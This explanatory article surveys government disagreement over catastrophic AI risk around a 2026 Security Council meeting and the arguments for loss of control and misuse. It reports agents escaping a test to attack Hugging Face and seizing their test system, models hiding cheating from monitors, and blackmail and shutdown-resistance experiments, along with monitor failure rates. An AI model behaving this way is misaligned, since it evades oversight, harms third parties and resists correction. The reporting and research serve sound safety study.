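# Catastrophic AI Risk: How Governments Disagree, and the Case For and Against Safety Oversight

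## What governments disagree about

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems such as electricity or finance, or a permanent loss of human control. Human extinction is the extreme case. Governments disagree about whether this risk is real, whether they should act on it, and whether they should act together. They aired all three disagreements on 23 September 2026 at the United Nations Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security. The Council had discussed AI before, but according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems.

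### The Security Council meeting

France, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency that month, convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Barrot told reporters beforehand that France had called the session because companies had lost control of certain models that summer and those models had got into technology firms' systems, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). The main case involved AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, for example by running code or using websites. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

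Earlier Council meetings on AI had ranged more widely. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists a British meeting in July 2023 and an American one in December 2024. At the British meeting, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025) reports that South Korea's debate in September 2025 dealt with how AI was transforming warfare. According to the United Nations' published record, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told that debate that the only way forward was "resilience". A year later, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, put testing and transparency ahead of resilience.

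According to ABC Color, four questions framed the 2026 meeting: what risks rapid advances in AI pose to world peace, how states and others should respond, which diplomatic and confidence-building measures could contain the danger, and how to evaluate and verify models as fast as companies develop them. France argued that AI belonged in the Security Council because it gives more people access to dual-use expertise (knowledge that serves both peaceful and harmful ends) in computing, biology and chemistry. This argument concerns misuse, the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm. A European diplomat whom The Straits Times quoted anonymously gave a different reason: algorithms that interact with one another might one day trigger a war. That is closer to loss of control, when people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that act against their intentions. The evidence for the two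 arguments is largely separate, so a government can accept either one and reject the other.

The Council heard four briefers. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), concentration of power, and loss of control (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said "We could lose control of the future to AI" (The Free Press Journal, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*, 2026).

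Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, the company attacked in July, gave the Council a different view. He wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents, but he thought the biggest risk was "asymmetry", meaning a few companies and countries have powerful AI and everyone else does not. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* reported that he also objected to "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery.

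Many people suspect that AI companies talk up the danger as a form of marketing. Bengio said he understood the distrust, but that many independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. Their validation addresses whether the behaviour happened, but not how far it points towards a catastrophe. Bengio himself said that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

States drew opposite conclusions from the same briefing. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Miliband said of the company heads' warnings that "we cannot ignore them", because "they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, saw no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structures", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China's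 ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer cooperation and in the same speech attacked unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony". Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, feared that "the cost of today's hesitation" would become "tomorrow's catastrophe", The Free Press Journal reported.

### What makes a risk catastrophic

Most of the harm that AI does today falls short of catastrophe. A hiring program marks down women, a chatbot spreads a false rumour, or a firm replaces its clerks with software. The harm is sometimes serious, but the people affected can complain, a court or regulator can investigate, and the developer can fix the next version. A catastrophe is much larger and may leave nobody able to fix anything. Societies learned to regulate cars and medicines partly by studying accidents, and that method fails if the first accident is a catastrophe. The evidence then has to be indirect and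 gathered beforehand, from tests, small incidents and reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet. Much of the dispute between governments is about how much weight to give such evidence.

The line between catastrophic and lesser harms is not always clear. Using AI to shut down one hospital is a serious crime, but using it to shut down a country's power grid for weeks may be a catastrophe. Very large job losses could upset a whole society and still fall outside the definition. Concentration of power, which Bengio put on his list, fits awkwardly because humans would still be in control, though only a few of them. The break-ins of summer 2026 were far below the threshold, but they matter to this debate as possible early signs.

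How often governments mention AI is therefore a poor guide to what they think about catastrophic risk. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly that September, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But the UN picked out the themes of "control, accountability and equitable access", and a president can ask for affordable access to AI without endorsing a warning about extinction.

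Three terms recur in these arguments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its developers or users intended, and it is the usual explanation of how people might lose control of AI. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human involvement. The worry is that people would have less time to notice and correct a misaligned system.

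Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents should use the word, or "SI" for short, in place of "artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. So when Kratsios told the Security Council a day later that the United States rejected a "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", he meant AI in general.

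### Three questions

Governments disagree about at least three questions, namely whether catastrophic AI risk is real, whether they should act on it, and whether they should act together. Dividing them into those that worry about AI and those that don't is therefore too coarse. Acting here means safety oversight, which is any government power or duty meant to find and limit severe AI risks, from incident reporting to licensing. Acting together means international oversight, which is safety oversight under rules, standards or bodies that several states share, whether voluntary or binding.

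In the autumn of 2023, the British government acknowledged that AI could pose a catastrophic risk but declined to impose binding oversight. Days before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. In the same speech he declined to rush into regulation, arguing that a government cannot write sensible laws for something it does not yet fully understand. He was postponing regulation rather than ruling it out. He set up a public institute to study and test models, but it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and developers acquired no legal duties. The underlying disagreement is over whether governments must understand AI before they write rules, or whether they need rules, such as a duty to report, to gain that understanding.

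At the Council, Russia supported government control of AI but opposed sharing that control with other states. According to the Chinese-language dispatch *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's deputy ambassador said that minimising AI's risks means first of all ensuring human control over what AI does. He added that each state should decide on those controls at national level, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and rest on consensus. A state can hold this position without doubting the danger. The obvious reply is that AI agents can operate beyond the borders of the state that controls them. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website. Bengio told the Council that this was a threat "that none can contain alone". If he is right, poor controls in one state can harm another state even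 if its own controls are excellent.

A government can also dismiss warnings of catastrophe and still support testing AI models. Trump called the warnings a hoax on 14 September, according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*. Nine days later, Kratsios listed among his government's achievements work with the leading companies on testing new models and clearinghouses for fixing cybersecurity flaws, MeriTalk reported. These positions can be compatible, because a government that doesn't believe AI could cause extinction can still want to know whether a new model is good at hacking.

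### Forms of oversight, from weak to strong

Whether governments should act together depends a great deal on what they would be doing, since the forms of oversight differ enormously in strength.

The weakest option is sharing information. Governments and companies tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and good practice without taking on any obligations. Altman asked for secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Kratsios accepted this much. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices so that each country could build its own capacity.

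Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, for instance when an agent has left its test environment. This works only if everyone defines an incident the same way. If one company counts only break-ins that did damage and another counts every attempt, their reports can't be compared. This is presumably why Bengio asked for a common definition together with a shared reporting mechanism. Because reports come after the event, they can reveal a pattern of small failures but cannot protect against a first failure that is irreversible.

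Common test standards move the check to before a model's release. Under these standards, governments agree on how to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, so that results from London and Seoul are comparable. Altman and Amodei both asked the Council for such standards. A standard alone doesn't determine who runs the test or what happens after a bad result.

In an outside audit, someone other than the developer tests the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this for frontier models. How much an auditor can find depends on access, because a company that chooses what to show can leave things out. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. The first check would then come before the model exists, so the experts would have to judge a plan.

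Under licensing, a developer may not proceed after a bad result. Bengio compared this with the licensing of medicines, aviation and nuclear energy, and also wanted compulsory liability insurance. Licensing reverses the default under permissionless innovation, which Kratsios named as the American aim. That principle holds that new technology should be allowed by default and regulated only when harm is shown. The opposing precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify limits before the harm is proven. A strict licence requires the developer to show that a model is safe, instead of requiring critics to show that it is dangerous. This matters most when there is little evidence, because the side with the burden of proof then tends to lose.

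The strongest form is a binding limit with verification, in which states promise one another not to build or use certain systems and accept ways to check that each is keeping the promise. According to Xinhua, Amodei proposed that states build evaluation and verification systems for frontier AI.

This order is only rough. Amodei also suggested a narrow agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, which could be fully binding yet place almost no burden on a law-abiding developer, while a detailed reporting duty might be a heavy burden. Any of the weaker forms can be voluntary or compulsory, and national or international. So when a government rejects "global governance", it matters which form it is rejecting. Kratsios spoke against "a global regulator". In the same week, the United States reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents,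 which is near the weak end of the scale.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Governments first took up catastrophic AI risk together at a series of summits outside the UN. At the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and the hosts put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety.

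France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text dealt inadequately with national security and practical governance. That same month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country. Economic development and access to AI were high on the agenda.

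In little more than two years, the summit titles went from safety to action to impact. Governments may have lost interest in catastrophe, or the guest list may have grown to include many newcomers who cared more about getting AI than about restraining the few companies at the frontier. We can't tell which from the titles, because each host chose its own. Either way, the shift was short-lived, and loss of control was on the Security Council's agenda seven months after the New Delhi summit.

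Meanwhile, the UN had been building its own institutions. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set up a 39-member advisory body for one year, The Straits Times notes. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, created two lasting bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without prescribing policy. In September 2026, as the General Assembly opened, the panel published an account of the July attack on Hugging Face. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civic groups discuss what to do about AI. The General Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

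Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can require states or companies to do anything. The Security Council can, since its resolutions can bind every UN member. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a resolution, and one of them had just told the Council that it wanted no global governance of AI.

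## The argument that people could lose control of AI

The argument that people could lose control of AI has four premises:

1. AI systems are becoming able to do long tasks alone, including the research that produces better AI.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intend.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction.
4. People might not notice the problem, or might not react in time.

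The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the conclusion at about 41%. At 50% each, the figure is about 6%. People can therefore agree that every premise is plausible and still disagree widely about the danger.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors of the AI Security Institute, made a version of this argument to the British government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter is dated 29 November 2026, and the government published it the next day. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's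 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

The directors also set out doubts in their letter, according to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia. They did not know when AI development would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it, as could AI's weakness at interpreting ambiguous results. Much of their evidence came from the developers' own internal estimates. Burnham used stronger language. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that he told the committee "we're at the tipping point". He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in 2027.

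### Long tasks and AI research

One way to measure an AI system's independence is by the length of the tasks it can finish alone. AISI found that this length was doubling every eight months for hacking tasks. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

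Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped invent a training technique behind ChatGPT, later headed safety at the US government's AI testing body, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In three public lectures in Toronto that November, he cited a broader measure, a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by the time he spoke, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

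AI research is the task that matters most to this argument, because automating it could lead to recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* distinguishes recursive self-improvement from partial automation, in which people delegate a growing share of the research but still take part. Companies already automate a great deal of this research, but they have not reached recursive self-improvement, since people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

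In *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the German blog ai-monitor reports figures on automation from the letter to Burnham. An OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. Anthropic says its models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But these figures measure activity, and six days of agent work may bring much less than six days of progress if most of it is low-effort experiments that lead nowhere.

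METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 trying to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. Its researchers examined computing power, staffing and results for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that on Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80%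 of it to AI.

That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica notes. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the redactions avoided showing others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic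 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

Anthropic itself had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. Its public report in August described a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says a private version of the report was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Anthropic's and METR's findings are much closer than they sound, because "not yet two" and "about 1.9" are nearly the same, and both are uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below two.

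The technologist Ramez Naam raised a deeper objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He argued that better AI speeds up AI progress only weakly, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The strength of this feedback matters more than its existence. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 5%, which leads to a further 2.5%, and so on. The total levels off at about 20%. Progress keeps feeding on itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. A single doubling of pace, such as the one METR found, is compatible with either pattern.

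METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. But it was not confident, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, Infobae reported. Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, based on data he described as low-confidence. He was struck by AI's progress in mathematics, where he thought it had achieved more in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. But he conceded that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and more limited by computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*.

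METR published after Naam did, and its finding is somewhat more convincing because its own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The blogger thezvi, who is himself alarmed by the trend, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The premise does not require recursive self-improvement. AISI's directors argued that partial automation is dangerous if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, because companies then have to rely on other AI systems to check them. There is strong evidence that systems can do long tasks alone, even though the evidence for an intelligence explosion is weak.

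### What training produces

Developers do not write a model's goals into its code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so if cheating earns a high score, training strengthens cheating. In the version of his first lecture that he and Wiblin published, Christiano argued that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

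Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had produced this effect deliberately in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

Something similar happened outside a controlled experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how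 the test's scoring worked. The agents also tampered with records and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the test, Christiano said in his lecture. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor.

Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the real systems of other organisations during similar tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the first three dated back as far as April and that Anthropic described the tests as misconfigured. In one of them, a malicious software package that a model had published ran on 15 systems. These cases are harder to interpret than the Hugging Face attack. Mistaking a real company for a practice target is a different fault from pursuing the wrong goal, although the harm to the company may be the same.

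In the Australian case that the prime minister disclosed in September, an agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The case shows that such agents can get into government systems. But the access alone does not show what the agent was pursuing, or that OpenAI could no longer switch it off.

The incidents are good evidence that training can produce systems that break rules to raise a score. They came soon after the British government announced, in December 2025, that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. According to the announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, signs of autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments.

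The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. But he also says the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He predicts that future systems could close these large gaps, but the attack does not establish that they could.

A sceptic can go further and treat the whole episode as an engineering fault. OpenAI had asked agents to hack, the scoring left room for cheating, and the agents hacked too much. Engineers fix such faults, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix them because customers do not want software that cheats. Christiano partly accepts this. He expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current method better than even odds of controlling superintelligence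 (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). AISI's directors told Burnham that no known method fully ensures that models act as their developers intend (HeadTopics, *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*). That is a high standard, and no known method meets it for employees either, but a company can copy a flawed model thousands of times, and every copy has the same flaw.

### Why a system might resist correction

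The reasoning behind this premise is that an AI system has a better chance of reaching almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and has plenty of resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. For example, a system pursuing a high score would be less likely to get one if it were switched off or retrained, so preventing either would serve its goal even if it had no feelings or survival instinct.

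Consistent with this argument, some AI models have resisted being replaced or shut down in experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism.

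A serious weakness of such experiments is that they are artificial. The blackmail scenario left the model few other options, and a model trained on human fiction may have continued the story as a thriller would. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran an early version of the shutdown experiment in 2025 and found that the resistance vanished once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They attributed the earlier resistance to conflicting instructions that the models had misinterpreted. Palisade replied with further tests in which the instructions explicitly forbade interference, and some models still interfered, so unclear instructions explain only some of the resistance.

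Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a leading sceptic, has long argued that the drive to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence, so developers need not build it into machines. His argument works against the popular picture of a power-hungry robot, but less well against instrumental convergence, which does not require such a drive. A version of his objection still holds, because instrumental convergence applies best to a system with a lasting goal. Most of today's agents have goals that end with their task, which gives them little reason to secure their own future.

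Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained control of the system that was testing them. As the theory predicts, such control is a useful intermediate step for a system pursuing a score, but it falls far short of resisting human correction over months. This premise depends more on theory and artificial experiments than the other three do.

### Whether people would notice in time

Companies already run more agents than their employees can watch. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor's summary of the letter to Burnham. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts, and people read about 50 of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, missed 19% of known violations when AISI tested it as a monitor of another model. It missed 51% when AISI also showed it the other model's written reasoning, presumably because the reasoning made the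 violations look justified.

Testing has a similar problem. In AISI's evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra identified 85% of the runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in real use, so good results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared with Bengio as chair, had reported in February that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It concluded that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed about how likely such an outcome was.

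Outsiders may learn of a problem late because companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. People would also need to be able to respond once they noticed a problem. Christiano told Patel that slowing down in the middle of rapid progress would have serious drawbacks, because security at the leading companies is too weak to keep models and methods from being stolen. A company that stopped for safety could see a rival take its work and carry on. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he estimated fixing this would take months and possibly a year. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until security is fixed, and admits that few share this view.

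However, people did notice the incidents of 2026. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it within days, and OpenAI then contained its agents. Reading one flagged transcript in 2,000 may also be reasonable if most of the flags are false alarms. Imperfect monitors can also work well together. If three monitors each miss 19% of violations and fail independently, only about 0.7% of violations get past all three.

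That calculation is weak because it assumes monitors fail independently. Monitors built on the same model tend to miss the same things, so adding a second or third helps little. Even three independent monitors, each with a miss rate of 51%, would all miss about 13% of cases. The victim raised the alarm in July, but an agent working quietly inside the developer's own systems would have no outside victim to report it.

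### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative to this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades and with people in control. In later writing they stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable.

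Their case begins with the difference between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A model can pass a professional exam long before a firm can trust it with a client, because exams test what is easy to test. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, adoption is slower still, since institutions need time to gain experience and change how they work. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that AI progress had doubled, a puzzle that fits this account.

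Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. Humans owe their power mostly to tools and institutions rather than to their brains, which have changed little over thousands of years. People will keep gaining power in the same way by using AI tools. A very capable AI system would not automatically have power over them, because it would need access to money, machines and networks, and people decide whether to grant that access. A business would see an unreliable system fail at small jobs long before giving it a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider it highly speculative that a misaligned system would suddenly seize control.

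Narayanan and Kapoor also think control doesn't require a person to approve every action. Engineers have long managed dangerous systems with limited permissions, automatic cut-offs, audits and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI in these ways, and they treat deceptive behaviour by models as an engineering problem.

The 2026 incidents count against one step of this case. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people choose how much access a system gets, but the agents in July obtained access that nobody had granted, during a test and before any customer had used them. But the incidents also roughly fit the view that AI is a normal technology, because ordinary security measures would have reduced the damage and people dealt with the attack much as they deal with other cyberattacks.

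LeCun thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that these models are unreliable and handle unfamiliar situations badly. *Expansión* reported the same month that he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If LeCun and Marcus are right, systems capable of taking over are further away than Christiano thinks. But a hacking agent can do damage without general intelligence, and Marcus himself has called for government regulation of AI.

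The two camps agree on several points. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and humans may lose control. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that the alignment problem is unsolved and that AI systems should not control critical systems. They disagree mostly about whether AI that strong will arrive soon and how quickly people would hand it real responsibility.

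### How far the forecasts diverge

Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do now, while a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. He told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of this within three years. His highest figure, "something like a coin flip", applies only if people build AI as fast as they can and in the easiest way. He does not expect them to do that, so he hopes the true probability is much lower, but he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He added that all such figures are subjective opinions, with no quantitative model to support them.

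A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Infobae reported that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. His one-year figure therefore more than doubled in about two months. New evidence may justify the increase, but it also shows how weak the basis for such estimates is.

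Other specialists have become less worried. David Dalrymple, a researcher who long worked on mathematical guarantees for AI safety, had lowered his estimate of the chance of doom to 5% by July 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). The British government said in *Future risks of frontier AI Annex A* (2023) that the evidence could not rule out an existential threat, but that many experts considered one highly unlikely.

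Surveys of larger groups show similar gaps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months and hardly moved closer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute's June 2026 survey, found a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI demandingly, and the institute has warned that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress. Even so, both dates are at least two decades away, while Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of something stronger within a year.

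The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of expert. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. When they asked other researchers about the same outcome specifically through people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least one of those estimates is wrong.

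## The argument that AI could help people cause mass harm

Even an AI system that always did what its user asked could contribute to a catastrophe if the user wanted one. The argument about misuse therefore doesn't depend on misalignment. It has three premises of its own:

1. AI supplies expertise that few would-be attackers have.
2. Developers cannot keep that help from all of them, above all once anyone can download a model.
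3. Defences will not improve as fast as attacks.

The first premise matters because few people have both the wish and the ability to kill on a large scale. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in a million would attempt a biological attack and one in 10,000 has the skill to carry it out. If the wish and the skill are independent, about 6,000 of the world's roughly six billion adults would attempt an attack, but on average fewer than one of them would have the skill. If AI gave the skill to one adult in 100, about 60 of them would have it. Nobody knows the real numbers, and skill is not the only obstacle.

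### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether chatbots give beginners laboratory skills. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one.

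The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but even that difference could be due to chance.

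The trial would probably have missed a moderate effect. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. So the trial is good evidence against a huge effect from those models, but it cannot rule out a modest one.

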